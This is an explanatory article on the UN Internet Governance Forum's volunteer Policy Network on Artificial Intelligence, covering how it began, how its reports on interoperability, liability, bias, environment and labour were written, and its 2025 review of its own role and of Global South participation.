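# The UN Internet Governance Forum's Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence

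## What the network is and how it works

The Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence (PNAI) is a volunteer group, open to anyone, under the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a United Nations forum where governments, companies, technical experts and civil society discuss internet policy. The network started work in 2023. It publishes a report every year on how to govern AI and sends written submissions to other UN processes that deal with the subject. Neither the network nor the IGF can bind a government or a company to anything.

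### The Internet Governance Forum

The IGF grew out of the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN summit that ended in Tunis in November 2005. In the closing document, the Tunis Agenda, governments asked the UN Secretary-General to convene a forum for "multi-stakeholder policy dialogue", meaning dialogue open to business, the technical community, civil society and international organisations as well as states. The forum first met in autumn 2006 and had held twenty annual meetings by late 2025, according to the Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence's *PNAI Policy Brief 2025* (2025).

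Governments gave the new forum very little power. Under the Tunis Agenda, as quoted by the internet infrastructure website CircleID, the IGF "would have no oversight function" and would be a "neutral, non-duplicative and non-binding process". The agenda does allow the forum to make recommendations where appropriate, according to an IGF background document, and PNAI does so in its reports.

For twenty years the forum lived on a temporary mandate. The UN General Assembly extended it by ten years in 2015 and made the IGF permanent in December 2025, in a resolution that member states adopted by consensus, as the ITU's *WSIS+20 Review* records. (The ITU is the UN's telecommunications agency.)

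The Multistakeholder Advisory Group (MAG) and the IGF Secretariat run the IGF from year to year. The MAG plans the programme of the annual meeting and approves the policy networks. The Secretary-General appoints its members, who serve in a personal capacity and number 40 in 2026, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Secretary-General Renews 2026 Internet Governance Forum Multistakeholder Advisory Group Membership*. The Secretariat does the administrative work. It is part of the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs, works from the UN Office at Geneva, prepares the annual meetings and assists the MAG, according to Digital Watch's *IGF established*.

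The IGF also includes a loose collection of local forums, called national and regional initiatives. It counted more than 155 of them in 2023. Between annual meetings, groups carry out what the IGF calls intersessional work. These groups include Dynamic Coalitions on particular issues, Best Practice Forums, and Policy Networks, of which PNAI is one.

### How the network began

The secretariat sums up each annual meeting in a set of "Messages". The draft Messages from the 2022 meeting in Addis Ababa contained a suggestion that the IGF consider a policy network on AI to "review the implementation of different principles" using suitable tools and measurements. PNAI has quoted that passage ever since as the request that led to its creation.

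The final text, the Internet Governance Forum's *Addis Ababa IGF Messages* (2022), does not contain the suggestion. The secretariat took public comments on the Messages until 6 January 2023, as the Internet Governance Forum's *comment on igf messages* page shows, and the suggestion was dropped between the draft and the final version. Neighbouring passages also changed. A warning about harm to "gender and sexual minorities" became a more general one about vulnerable and marginalised groups. In their February 2023 proposal, the Internet Governance Forum's *Proposal for an IGF 2023-2024 Policy Network*, the network's founders attributed the passage to the "draft Addis Messages" and traced the idea to a main session at the meeting. The network's later reports left out the word "draft".

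Under the proposal, PNAI would become the "institutional home" for global research, debate and recommendations on AI policy, working in a two-year cycle. In 2023 the network would write a report on AI and data governance and a document on ethical principles and good practice. In 2024 it would develop shared principles for AI governance and recommend ways to implement them, in time to contribute to the Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital cooperation that UN member states were then preparing.

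The MAG considered the proposal on 28 February 2023. According to the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2023 MAG Meeting II* (2023), it approved PNAI and three other groups, for 2023 only, and asked for more emphasis on AI ethics. On 22 March the secretariat emailed the IGF's Dynamic Coalitions an invitation to join the network. Moreira (2023), in *Invitation to Join the IGF Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence!*, forwarded it to one coalition's members the same day. The network launched in May.

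None of the network's three yearly reports set out to do the review that the draft Messages had suggested, which was to check, with some form of measurement, whether existing AI principles are being put into practice. The first report came nearest. It compared existing policy measures in each of its subject areas, but cautioned that it was "not intended to be a comprehensive assessment" and was meant to start a conversation. The 2024 phase on shared principles did not go ahead as planned either. In the work plan for that year, the Internet Governance Forum (2024) gave the network the goal of identifying frameworks, principles and good practices, particularly in the Global South, and the volunteers wrote about liability, interoperability, the environment and labour. In 2025 the network examined its own role and asked people to suggest indicators, but these were for judging whether AI dialogues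 are inclusive.

Comparing written rules is a different task from the one described in the passage PNAI quotes. The comparison can still be useful, and a volunteer group could hardly have audited the conduct of governments and companies across dozens of countries.

### Who does the work

People join by subscribing to a public mailing list. The secretariat uses it to send invitations, drafts and meeting summaries, and members can use it for discussion. The main activity is a roughly monthly online meeting. The Internet Governance Forum's *Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence Meeting VII* (2023) lists 43 attendees at the last of these before the 2023 annual meeting, including the organisers and two invited speakers.

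A Multistakeholder Working Group within this community is responsible for turning the community's views into reports and other outputs. The Internet Governance Forum's *Members of the PNAI Multistakeholder Working Group* page lists 23 people, including staff of Microsoft, the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy economies), the Rwandan and Swiss governments, and civil society groups such as Derechos Digitales. The boundary between the working group and everyone else is loose. By 2025, the monthly calls, which anyone could attend, were called working group meetings. The group still has one formal function, which is that it should discuss and approve any official submission before it goes out in PNAI's name.

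Facilitators chair the meetings and steer the drafting. The 2023 facilitators were two MAG members, Amrita Choudhury of the Internet Society's Delhi chapter and Audace Niyonkuru of Digital Umuganda, a Rwandan organisation. Both continued in 2024, as the Internet Governance Forum's *Proposal for an IGF 2024 Policy Network on AI* shows, and Xiao Zhang joined them in 2025. For 2026 the MAG chose Niyonkuru and Rajendra Pratap Gupta, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2026 First Open Consultations and MAG Meeting* (2026).

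Volunteers write the reports. The secretariat contributes a consultant, Maikki Sipinen, who helped to coordinate the network and edited all three reports from 2023 to 2025. The network relies heavily on that post. In June 2026 the secretariat told the MAG that it could realistically support only four intersessional activities and that recruiting consultants depended on a timely decision (Internet Governance Forum, *IGF 2026 MAG Meeting II*, 2026).

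### One report, from outline to publication

The work plan for the 2023 report, for example, divided the job into five phases and allowed about five months in total (Internet Governance Forum, 2023).

In the first phase, open dialogue, members brainstormed, commented on each other's suggestions and settled on an outline. The plan had called for four or five focus areas, but the group ended up with three: the interoperability of AI governance (whether different countries' rules can work together), AI's relation to gender and race, and its relation to the environment. A sub-group took charge of each. In the second phase, members gathered information from desk research, their own knowledge, and talks by outside experts at the monthly calls.

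Teams then drafted the report. The Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence's *Strengthening multi-stakeholder approach to global AI governance* (2023) names 38 authors, some of whom wrote for more than one chapter. Yik Chan Chin of Beijing Normal University and Sergio Mayo Macías of the Aragon Institute of Technology led a team of 21 on interoperability. Umut Pajaro Velasquez, an independent researcher in Colombia, and Isabelle Lois of the Swiss communications office led 11 people on gender and race. Shamira Ahmed of the Data Economy Policy Hub in South Africa led a team of six, including herself, on the environment.

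In the fourth phase, consultation, anyone could comment publicly on each paragraph of the draft for about ten days. The facilitators had planned to hold the consultation from 12 to 19 September, according to their slides for the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence Multistakeholder Working Group 6th meeting* (2023), but the draft was about a week late. The Internet Governance Forum's *Consultation* (2023) page opened on 19 September with a deadline of 27 September, which the network extended by two days at its call on 26 September. This was a short time to review a report of more than forty pages, especially for a national initiative that wanted to consult its own members first.

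The text changed between the draft and the final version. The draft said that the report contributes to the Global Digital Compact. The final version says that it contributes to "the discussion on the topics of" the Compact, a more modest claim that is easier to defend. Similarly, "AI is an essential tool" for global challenges became "AI can be an essential tool". It is not clear whether these corrections came from commenters or from the editor.

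The founders had wanted the network to learn from AI policies in "non-latinate languages", because so much of the existing material is in English and other European languages. The introduction to the 2023 draft instead says "Latinate languages", which reverses the meaning. The error remained after the consultation, and the network repeated it in its 2025 brief. The error is small, but it suggests that few people were checking the text closely.

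The last phase was publication. The network had at most nine days for the final edit before the annual meeting opened in Kyoto on 8 October, and it held its own session on 11 October. The timing has varied since. In 2025 the annual meeting was in June, and the network finished its report in November, after a survey, two public sessions and another round of written comments.

The 2023 work plan included no vote and did not require the MAG or any government to approve the text. The network invited several groups, including the MAG, to comment.

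### Formal limits

PNAI has a mandate for one year at a time. Its founders asked for two years, and the MAG gave them one. The MAG has renewed the network each year since, most recently for 2026, but each renewal has been based on a new proposal, so PNAI lacks the permanence that the General Assembly gave the IGF. A group with a one-year mandate can plan a report but would struggle to plan a study lasting several years, such as the review of principles described above.

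The Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence (PNAI) has "no dedicated budget for implementing actions", according to a footnote in its 2025 brief. In the same footnote, PNAI describes publishing recommendations as the way it can make a case for resources or permanent status. When it recommends a programme, even one of its own, it is therefore proposing that others pay for it and carry it out.

The 2023 and 2025 reports open with a notice that their views "do not necessarily reflect those of the United Nations Secretariat", and the Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence's *The AI Governance We Want, Call to action* (2024) carries a similar disclaimer. This is standard wording that the IGF also puts on its Messages, but it accurately describes these documents.

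Calling one of these documents "a UN report" is therefore only partly accurate. A UN forum hosts the network, a UN secretariat's consultant edits the text, and the 2025 brief's imprint page names the Department of Economic and Social Affairs. But UN member states did not negotiate the recommendations the way they negotiate a General Assembly resolution, and no one is obliged to follow them or even reply.

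Each chapter is the work of the volunteers who wrote it, the people who joined the calls, and those who sent comments before the deadline. The recommendations therefore do not show that the whole IGF community agrees. In 2023 the authors included staff of UNESCO, UN Women and the ITU, which may make the report look more official than it is. The author list gives their employers but does not commit those agencies to what they wrote.

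## The 2023 and 2024 reports: interoperability, liability, bias, environment and labour

Interoperability and the environment are the only themes that the network covered in both its 2023 and its 2024 report.

### Interoperability

When the volunteers began writing in 2023, the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, China had issued binding rules, and Brazil and Canada had draft laws. A company that sells AI across borders has to deal with all of these. The drafting team wanted to know whether such rules could work together.

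In the Internet Governance Forum's *Strengthening multistakeholder approach to global AI governance* (2023), the team defined interoperability of AI governance as a framework with three parts:

- the tools, measures and mechanisms that guide and develop AI
- interactions and connections among stakeholders
- agreed ways to communicate and cooperate.

The team considered all three necessary, though it added in a footnote that countries do not need identical frameworks. It acknowledged that the definition was "not based on a systematic survey" and came from consensus among its members, who included officials, technical experts, company staff and civil society representatives.

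In an annex, the team quoted an older OECD definition, which describes interoperability in privacy law as the ability of different legal regimes to work together so that data can cross borders with consistent protection. Anyone can check whether data is crossing borders on those terms. The PNAI definition lists components instead, and it gives no way to tell whether two countries' AI rules are interoperable, or more interoperable than they were a year earlier.

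The team then went through policies in China, India, Southeast Asia, Africa, the Caribbean and Latin America. Internationally, it found agreement on principles and disagreement about how to regulate. For the more technologically advanced Asian countries, it thought research exchanges and voluntary codes more feasible than hard law. It ended with eight recommendations:

1. Define and agree on what needs a global answer.
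2. Encourage public and private investment in governance infrastructure, including international funding programmes.
3. Strengthen legislative cooperation, in line with human rights.
4. Foster regional multistakeholder initiatives and link them globally.
5. Strengthen capacity building through workshops, conferences and online courses.
6. Reduce regional disparities by adapting proven practices for regions at an earlier stage.
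7. Monitor and evaluate progress.
8. Uphold and strengthen the IGF, including PNAI.

In the last item, the team asked for support for the IGF, the body that produced the list. There is a reasonable case for this, since the IGF brings together people who might not otherwise meet. But the team offered no evidence that a stronger IGF would make AI rules more compatible, and the advice carries less weight because the IGF is recommending itself.

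The Policy Brief by Friedman Levy, Pajaro Velasquez and colleagues (2024) keeps the 2023 definition and applies it to law, technical standards and data. The interoperability sub-group found many regional and multilateral frameworks but nothing that coordinates them globally.

The sub-group proposed that officials check laws in two steps, first screening existing legislation for barriers, such as limits on where an organisation may store data, and then assessing whether different countries' laws are compatible. It considered risk categories particularly difficult, because a system that one country treats as high-risk may face few obligations in another. It also warned against achieving compatibility by lowering legal standards to a level that everyone already meets.

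Its best example on technical standards is a joint exercise by Singapore and the United States. Officials mapped AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework, to the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), so that a company using one can see how its work corresponds to the other. The sub-group concluded that AI does not always need a common international standard the way railway tracks do. This is sensible, but both frameworks are voluntary, and mapping two binding laws onto each other would be harder.

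The sub-group recommended a global framework for sharing AI training data and an international "data commons", where countries could securely share anonymised datasets on subjects such as healthcare or transport.

A hypothetical case shows how far these ideas apply. A company in country A sells software that ranks job applicants to employers in countries B and C. Country B treats hiring software as high-risk and requires an outside auditor to test it on applicants' data from every market where the company sells it. Country C has only voluntary guidelines on AI, but its privacy law prohibits sending applicants' data abroad.

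Shared tools and measures would help the company, which could run one set of bias tests and use the results in both countries if B's audit requirements and C's guidelines correspond. Interactions among stakeholders would help the regulators, because officials in C might hear about a fault that job applicants had found in B. Agreed ways to communicate would give both countries a common definition of "bias" and a channel for reporting problems.

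The auditor still can't get the data from country C, because the two rules conflict and one government would have to change its rule or grant an exemption. The 2024 legal screening would reveal the conflict. The sub-group recommended "compatibility mechanisms" to reconcile divergent rules, but did not specify who would decide. The definition is therefore useful for sorting a company's problems but much less useful where governments disagree.

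The network discussed the brief with six outside panellists in Riyadh on 17 December 2024. According to the Internet Governance Forum's *AI Governance We Want* (2024), Anita Gurumurthy of IT for Change, an Indian organisation, distinguished technical from legal interoperability and considered both crucial. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, supported common standards but wanted AI systems to respect different traditions and histories. The record contains little open disagreement, but it is less reliable on what panellists disputed than on what they added, because all four rapporteurs had also worked on the brief and wrote that it made "a compelling case".

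### Liability

Liability here means legal and financial responsibility for harm that an AI system causes. Friedman Levy and colleagues argued that it has an advantage over audits because a court can award damages for a harm that nobody foresaw, while an auditor looks for kinds of harm specified in advance. Liability therefore gives companies a reason to look for risks that no regulator has listed. They credited it with encouraging seatbelts, airbags, allergen labels and better drug warnings.

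AI makes fault hard to assign for two reasons. First, AI systems are opaque, so a court may be unable to find out how a system weighed its inputs, and even the developers cannot fully predict what it will produce. Second, a data provider, a model developer, a software company and a professional user may all have contributed to one bad result.

The team wrote that liability can adapt to new risks without constant regulatory updates, but also reported legal experts' view that traditional liability frameworks do not suit AI. Both can be true only if legislators first settle who must prove what and which records companies must disclose, so that courts can then adapt liability to new risks.

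The team gave the example of a medical diagnostic system that misses a critical but treatable condition because of biases in its training data. The team asked whether the healthcare provider, the developer of the medical application or the company behind the underlying model should pay, or whether they should share the cost, and left the question open.

If the patient sues for ordinary negligence, they have to show that someone was careless. The hospital can reply that it bought an approved product. The application developer can reply that it never saw the underlying model's training data, and the model company that it built a general-purpose system, not a diagnostic one. All three may be telling the truth, and the patient could lose against each of them.

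Strict liability, the usual standard for defective products, removes the need to prove carelessness. The patient must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, which is difficult without access to the system. Brazil's draft AI bill, as the team described it, would impose strict liability for high-risk systems and, for other systems, presume the company was at fault unless it proved otherwise.

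The team reported three options for dividing compensation among those liable, which the European Parliament's research service had put forward for further study: presume equal shares, protect small and medium-sized companies, or protect companies further down the chain and place more responsibility on those at the start. In the medical case, equal shares would be simple but could make a careful hospital pay as much as a careless developer. Protecting small companies could leave the patient without full compensation if the application developer was both small and at fault.

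#### The "chain of responsibility"

The team took this idea from Australia's Heavy Vehicle National Law. Under that approach, as the team described it, each party must make sure that the next one can meet safety and quality standards. The model company would have to check that the application developer could test for biased results, and the application developer would have to check that the hospital could use the tool safely.

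Elsewhere in the chapter, the team used the same phrase for a heavier burden on the companies that build the underlying models. A model company that had checked its customer properly would have a good defence under the Australian rule, but could remain the main defendant under a rule that puts most of the burden on it. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download would also have trouble checking the next party, because it does not know who that is.

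The team recommended only that someone investigate whether the framework could apply to AI. The investigator would first have to choose between the two meanings.

#### What has happened in the EU

The team considered the EU the most advanced jurisdiction on AI liability and discussed two EU measures, which have since had different outcomes.

The revised Product Liability Directive became law in late 2024 as Directive (EU) 2024/2853. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that companies place on the market after that date.

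The AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to bring claims based on fault, never got past the proposal stage. The European Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement.

The surviving directive resolves part of the team's question about the patient. The patient can claim against the maker of the medical application and, if the underlying model was a defective component, against the model company too. Where both are liable, either may have to pay the full amount. National law still governs claims that the hospital was careless. The directive does much less for someone denied a loan by a biased system, because neither discrimination nor purely financial loss is enough by itself for a claim. Biased lending was among the harms the team described in its passage on Africa.

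#### Who would create the task force?

The team's most prominent proposal is a Global AI Liability Task Force. Experts from different jurisdictions would develop harmonised principles that each country could adapt, and would explore an international framework. The team hoped this would stop companies from seeking out the most lenient jurisdiction and help countries that lack the resources to build a liability regime alone.

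It did not specify who should set up the task force, fund it or receive its conclusions. PNAI has no budget for it. The UN Commission on International Trade Law, which drafts model laws for states to adopt, could plausibly host it, though the team did not suggest this. The team called the Council of Europe's AI convention a promising starting point because it provides for remedies and international cooperation.

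The team also offered the Montreal Convention, which governs airlines' liability on international flights, as a model. It said the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, had negotiated the convention, but states adopted it at a conference that the UN's aviation agency convened. This matters because principles drafted by a group of experts can become a treaty only if governments agree to them.

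The team also recommended writing ethical AI standards, such as those of the professional engineering body IEEE, into liability rules. One of the chapter's 20 authors was from IEEE. Standards could help a judge decide what counts as reasonable care, but they could also protect a company that met the standard and still harmed the patient. The team did not discuss that risk.

In Riyadh, Jimena Viveros, a member of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, called for criminal responsibility throughout the life of an AI system. The team had left this out because its members came from countries with very different criminal justice systems. The Internet Governance Forum recorded criminal responsibility as a possible subject for future work, along with rules to make operators of AI systems liable and have them bear the associated costs. Operator liability would be a smaller addition, since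 the brief already covers "deployers", the organisations that put AI systems into use. On opacity, Gurumurthy said that trade secrets can hinder transparency, but that carefully written rules could make some of the information public.

### Race and gender

The 2023 chapter on bias discusses Brazil's Emergency Aid programme, which the government created during the Covid-19 pandemic with a special focus on women. People applied through a mobile app. An algorithm checked their details against government records and the eligibility criteria, then granted or refused the benefit without human involvement.

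The records were often out of date, so the algorithm missed recent changes in people's income and circumstances, and many who needed help did not get it. They had few administrative ways to challenge a refusal, so most had to go to court, and the state could offer only limited legal assistance to the poorest applicants. But the programme reached a large part of the population quickly, and research cited in the chapter suggests that the early payments raised the incomes of very vulnerable people. According to the chapter, human staff could not have done this in the time available.

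The Brazilian case fits the chapter's theme only loosely. The chapter gives no separate figures for women, and the failures it describes came from old data and the lack of an appeals process. The audit for racial or gender bias that it recommends might have missed both problems. None of its ten recommendations includes a quick administrative appeal to a human official, the remedy the case most obviously suggests.

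The chapter also needs checking against its sources. It states that Black students at MIT had to wear white masks to enter parts of the university's buildings. This appears to refer to the researcher Joy Buolamwini, who has described putting on a white mask so that face-detection software would register her face while she worked on a project.

### Environment

For 2023, the environment team chose a study of food security in southern Malawi. Gholami, Knippenberg, Campbell and colleagues (2022) applied machine learning to household survey data from an aid programme to predict which communities would run short of food and direct help to them. Location and people's own assessment of their welfare were the best predictors.

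The team concluded from this study that AI has a significant role in transforming food systems. The study does not support that conclusion, because it concerns prediction, and the team reported neither how accurate the predictions were nor whether any household received help because of them. The team was more careful about precision farming, warning that farmers could become locked into unfavourable contracts with technology companies and that small farms could lose out.

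In 2024 the environment sub-group moved from uses of AI to the environmental footprint of generative AI. It traced the effects from hardware through cloud platforms and models to applications and services. Its main complaint was that most developers do not publish the data needed to measure these effects. It therefore asked governments and international organisations to create standard metrics, and suggested kilograms of carbon dioxide per hour of computation or per task as possible indicators.

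This is one of the more concrete ideas in either report, but emissions per task can fall while total emissions rise. The sub-group itself cited Google's reported greenhouse gas emissions, which were 48% higher in 2023 than in 2019. Some of the sub-group's other figures are less reliable. For example, it said that training "a large natural language model like GPT-3" was estimated to emit as much as five cars do over their lifetimes, but that estimate dates from 2019 and OpenAI did not release GPT-3 until 2020.

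The Riyadh panellists broadly agreed with the sub-group. Meena Lysko, a South African consultant, wanted stricter regulation and comprehensive metrics. Gurumurthy suggested drawing on wider environmental law and giving powerful countries particular responsibilities.

### Labour

The labour sub-group described the use of AI in the workplace, such as software that screens CVs or monitors employees, and the human work that AI systems depend on. People in the Global South increasingly do this work, which includes labelling and cleaning training data and moderating content.

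Its clearest proposal is that organisations set up joint committees, with equal numbers of workers and managers, to oversee the introduction of AI. This would give employees some influence before a system is in place, but it would do less for the data workers. A committee in the company using an AI system would not normally represent people who labelled the system's training data for a contractor in another country.

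Benifei compared AI's effect on work to that of electricity and the internet, and argued for lifelong learning and changes to public budgets. Lysko raised child labour in mining, which was not in the sub-group's summary of the issues.

### How specific the recommendations are

The 2023 report contains 33 recommendations, and the summary of the 2024 brief contains another 27. To act on one, a government official would need to know who should do what and how to tell whether it worked. The table shows whether one or two recommendations from each theme provide this information.

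| Recommendation | Who should act | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor progress on interoperability (2023) | Not stated | None |
| Create cross-border environments for testing AI (2024) | Not stated | None |
| Establish a Global AI Liability Task Force (2024) | Not stated | None |
| Assess and collect data on racial discrimination in AI (2023) | Governments | None |
| Put gender targets with deadlines into national AI policies (2023) | Governments, by implication | Calls for targets but proposes none |
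| Create standard environmental metrics for generative AI (2024) | Governments and international organisations | Possible indicators, but no target |
| Set up joint committees on AI at work (2024) | Organisations that use AI | Equal numbers of workers and managers |

Most of these recommendations describe an action, and about half name who should take it, usually a category as broad as "governments". None of the 60 sets a deadline. The joint committees come closest to meeting all three requirements because an outsider could count the seats, although the count would not show whether the committee had changed anything.

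Some vagueness is to be expected from volunteers who had to agree on a text across many countries and professions and could not assign work to anyone. But it makes it hard to tell whether the recommendations influenced policy, because any later government policy on AI training or international cooperation would be consistent with several of them whether or not anyone in that government had read them. The Riyadh session produced a request for detailed guidance on putting the brief's recommendations into practice.

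## The 2025 review and participation from the Global South

At the start of 2025, the Internet Governance Forum's *Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence (PNAI)* page announced a year of work on interoperability, liability, the environment and labour, the subjects of the network's last report. The brief that the network finished in November mentions these mainly as past work and discusses how the network should change to have more effect.

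### Why the subject changed

The members had already chosen a different plan by February. In the Internet Governance Forum's *Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence (PNAI) Work Plan Proposal for 2025*, they proposed concentrating on a few areas because governments were discussing whether to renew the IGF and the annual meeting would be in June, only six months after the previous one. They promised a report on how the IGF could help carry out the Global Digital Compact from 2026. The published plan's description of that report ends mid-sentence, after "This may include".

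The subject then narrowed twice. At the April call, *Multistakeholder Working Group Meeting I in 2025* (Internet Governance Forum, 2025), members were still discussing the Compact, and one suggestion was to sort AI issues into seven categories, starting with safety and security. In May, at *Multistakeholder Working Group Meeting II in 2025* (Internet Governance Forum, 2025), the facilitators described the goal as a plan for the IGF to "maximize its impact" as a platform for discussing AI, and participants agreed. By November, the central question was about PNAI.

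The clearest explanation comes from the Internet Governance Forum's September minutes, *Multistakeholder Working Group Meeting VI in 2025* (2025), which describe the report as PNAI's way to argue for "more permanency or resources". PNAI has good reason to argue for these because it has a one-year mandate and no budget. But this makes the report partly a request for funding, written by people who want the network to continue. It calls PNAI's international network "unmatched" without comparing it with any other.

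The brief was also longer than planned. Slides for the Internet Governance Forum's *Multistakeholder Working Group 5th meeting in 2025* (2025) set out a plan for about six pages, but the final text has 24, plus annexes.

### The evidence behind the brief

The network gathered ideas through a webinar, a session at the annual meeting and a survey, and discussed them at its monthly calls.

The webinar took place on 3 June. The Internet Governance Forum's *IGF in the Global AI Dialogue* (2025) lists 87 participants, including the organisers. Four of the six panellists came from the IGF's own national, youth and thematic groups. The other two were Thomas Schneider, a Swiss official who also represented the Council of Europe's AI committee, and Lucia Russo of the OECD.

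One suggestion was that PNAI should combine all the AI messages from IGF sessions into a single paper and take it to the bodies writing AI frameworks. Another was that PNAI should stop being a group within the IGF and become a venue where other organisations exchange information. A third was to use the IGF as a "test bed" to check whether existing AI rules work in practice, which would have resembled the review of principles that the network's founders cited in 2023. The summary does not attribute these suggestions, so it is unclear how much support each had.

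#### The Lillestrøm session

On 25 June the network held its session at the annual meeting in Lillestrøm, Norway. Shuyan Wu of China Mobile's research institute argued that no country could deal with AI's risks alone, and wanted databases of good practice. Mario Nobile, head of Italy's digital agency, said the important divide was between people who know, manage and govern AI and people who do not. Ivana Bartoletti of the technology company Wipro wanted AI governance to fit existing law on human rights, privacy and discrimination.

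The two panellists from civil society were more critical. Paloma Lara-Castro of Derechos Digitales presented research on how Latin American governments use AI in public services. She found that governments often skip human rights assessments and hand sensitive decisions to unregulated third parties, according to the session report *IGF 2025 Global AI Governance* (Nisar, Zunair and colleagues, 2025). William Bird of Media Monitoring Africa compared the AI industry to colonialism, because companies collect data in Africa and process it elsewhere without local benefit or control. Digital Watch's *Global AI Governance* (2025) reports that he wanted African states to act together and impose a "digital development tax" on multinational technology companies. Kossi Amessin, an audience member from Benin, asked how African laboratories could train AI when the data is stored in data centres abroad.

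The speakers differed more over remedies than over the problem. Wu emphasised cooperation and shared examples, whereas Bird wanted to tax the companies. Several speakers called for harmonised frameworks, but the audience also asked whether a universal framework was right or whether rules should depend on context. Nisar and colleagues called for shared standards "adaptable to diverse regional contexts". Both sides could accept that wording because it leaves open how far a country may adapt a shared standard.

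The rapporteurs also wrote that trust must come from enforcement and redress, "not voluntary compliance". This is a firmer position than in 2023, when the interoperability team favoured voluntary codes for some Asian countries. The 2025 brief doesn't discuss the difference.

#### The survey

The survey opened in June, and the organisers extended its deadline from 30 June to 15 September. It drew 24 responses, 20 from people already taking part in IGF activities and four from people who were not.

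A survey like this is useful for collecting ideas, because even one respondent can point out a problem that the organisers missed. But 24 answers are very weak evidence of how common a view is. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way, and this sample was not random, because respondents chose whether to take part. The four outsiders are far too few to represent the governments, companies and communities that have never dealt with the IGF, and PNAI most needs to hear from those groups if it wants to know why they stay away.

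The questions also presupposed that PNAI should have a role in coordinating the IGF's work on AI. Respondents could say what that role should be and how the IGF could have more impact. No question covered whether the network should continue or whether another body could do the job better, though there was a space for other comments.

*Survery Request by the Policy Network on AI* (Hellerstein, 2025) forwarded the survey to another IGF mailing list, and the internet pioneer Vint Cerf asked whether the list would get the results. Yik Chan Chin, who had co-led the 2023 interoperability team, replied that the report would incorporate them. The Policy Network published the number of responses and the split between IGF participants and outsiders, but it did not break the responses down by country or profession or summarize the answers, so readers can't trace a recommendation back to the survey.

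Late respondents had less influence too. The secretariat's consultant used input from May to August to prepare "starting point texts" for the four main themes. Responses sent in September met the deadline but came too late for those texts. Members could still comment on the texts and on the full draft in October.

### How many contributors come from the Global South

PNAI's founders wanted to include people whom AI policy debates usually leave out, particularly in the Global South. The names in its documents provide partial evidence of whether it has included them.

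The table counts people by the country printed beside their name or, for the leaders of the 2023 drafting teams, the country where they worked. The Global South here means Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, and developing Asia. Developing Asia would include the Gulf states, but nobody on these lists is counted under one. China has its own column, which includes Hong Kong, because it sides with developing countries in many UN negotiations but has one of the world's leading AI industries.

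| Group | People | Global South, without China | China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders of the 2023 drafting teams | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Team for key messages and list of AI forums, 2025 | 19 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Authors of proposed future topics, 2025 | 12 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Proofreaders, 2025 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| All 2025 contributors above, each counted once | 27 | 14 | 1 | 12 |

Just over half of the 2025 contributors were in the Global South, excluding China: six in Asia, five in Africa and three in Latin America. That is a respectable share for a volunteer group, though these regions have roughly two thirds of the world's population. The United States had four contributors, more than any other country. No contributors were from the Middle East, Central Asia, the Caribbean or the Pacific islands. The count leaves out the full author lists of 2023 and 2024, so it can't show whether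 participation has grown.

A person's affiliation may not match their nationality. A Kenyan researcher at a German university would count as German here, and a German aid worker in Nairobi might count as Kenyan. Bartoletti is affiliated with Wipro, an Indian company, but the organisers listed her under the UN's Western European and Others group.

All five leaders of the 2023 teams also appear in the records of the network's 2025 work. Their experience helps the network, but newcomers join people who have already worked together for some time.

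#### What keeps people out

The Lillestrøm panellists named visas, funding and language as barriers to taking part in international AI discussions. PNAI avoids many of the visa and funding problems by meeting online, and its members acknowledged in the brief that online discussion matters for people who cannot afford to travel. But a poor connection can also keep someone out of a video call, and the session report does not list connectivity among the barriers the panellists named.

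The language barrier is harder to solve. Wu could speak Chinese in Lillestrøm because the annual meeting provided interpretation. For its own work, the network recommended looking into AI tools that could collect comments in different languages. Such tools would help people send comments, but they would also need to understand the draft and follow the discussion.

Meeting times and software are also obstacles. The 2025 calls started between 13:00 and 14:30 UTC, which is afternoon in Africa and after midnight in Fiji. No single time suits everyone, but rotating the time would spread the inconvenience. Members answered the survey on a Google form and commented on drafts in Google Docs, but Google's services are blocked in mainland China. The secretariat also circulated some texts as PDFs, which would have helped members there read them.

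The facilitators knew that open invitations might not be enough. In July, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Multistakeholder Working Group Meeting IV in 2025* (2025), they were preparing small discussions to get feedback from particular groups, such as the Chinese or African communities. The brief's description of how the network gathered input does not include any such discussions.

#### Presence and influence

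A name on a list shows that someone took part. It doesn't show that the person changed anything.

The session report annexed to the brief records a proposal by Bird, a main panelist, to tax technology companies, along with calls for African-led data infrastructure. Neither is among the brief's recommendations, probably because its subject had changed to how PNAI should work. Still, African participants raised some of the most concrete demands of the session, and the network made no recommendation on them.

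Participants from the Global South had more direct influence on the list of future topics. The people who proposed topics also finalised the text on each one, and seven of the 12 authors were in the Global South outside China. However, the list does not commit the network to anything.

A better record would show who proposed each recommendation, who changed it and whether it stayed in the final text. PNAI could compile this from its drafts and comments with little effort. Without it, readers might not see that a few people made the decisions, even if the author list were balanced.

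### What the network recommended for itself

The brief contains dozens of suggestions. Five matter most here:

- **A permanent AI track.** PNAI would become a continuous, year-round process within the IGF, with "consistent resources".
- **Regional leads.** In a 2026 pilot, two active members from each region would join the working group and be responsible for strengthening their region's participation.
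- **Onboarding and mentoring.** New members, especially from the least developed countries and small islands, would get a regular introduction and an experienced partner.
- **Contributor data.** The network would publish figures on its active contributors every year, to avoid domination by one region or profession.
- **A hub for the IGF's work on AI.** PNAI would consult the IGF's other groups, keep track of their AI projects and hold a yearly online session where they present results.

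Several of these are easier to check than the recommendations in the earlier reports, because anyone can see whether the network has appointed regional leads or published a table of contributors.

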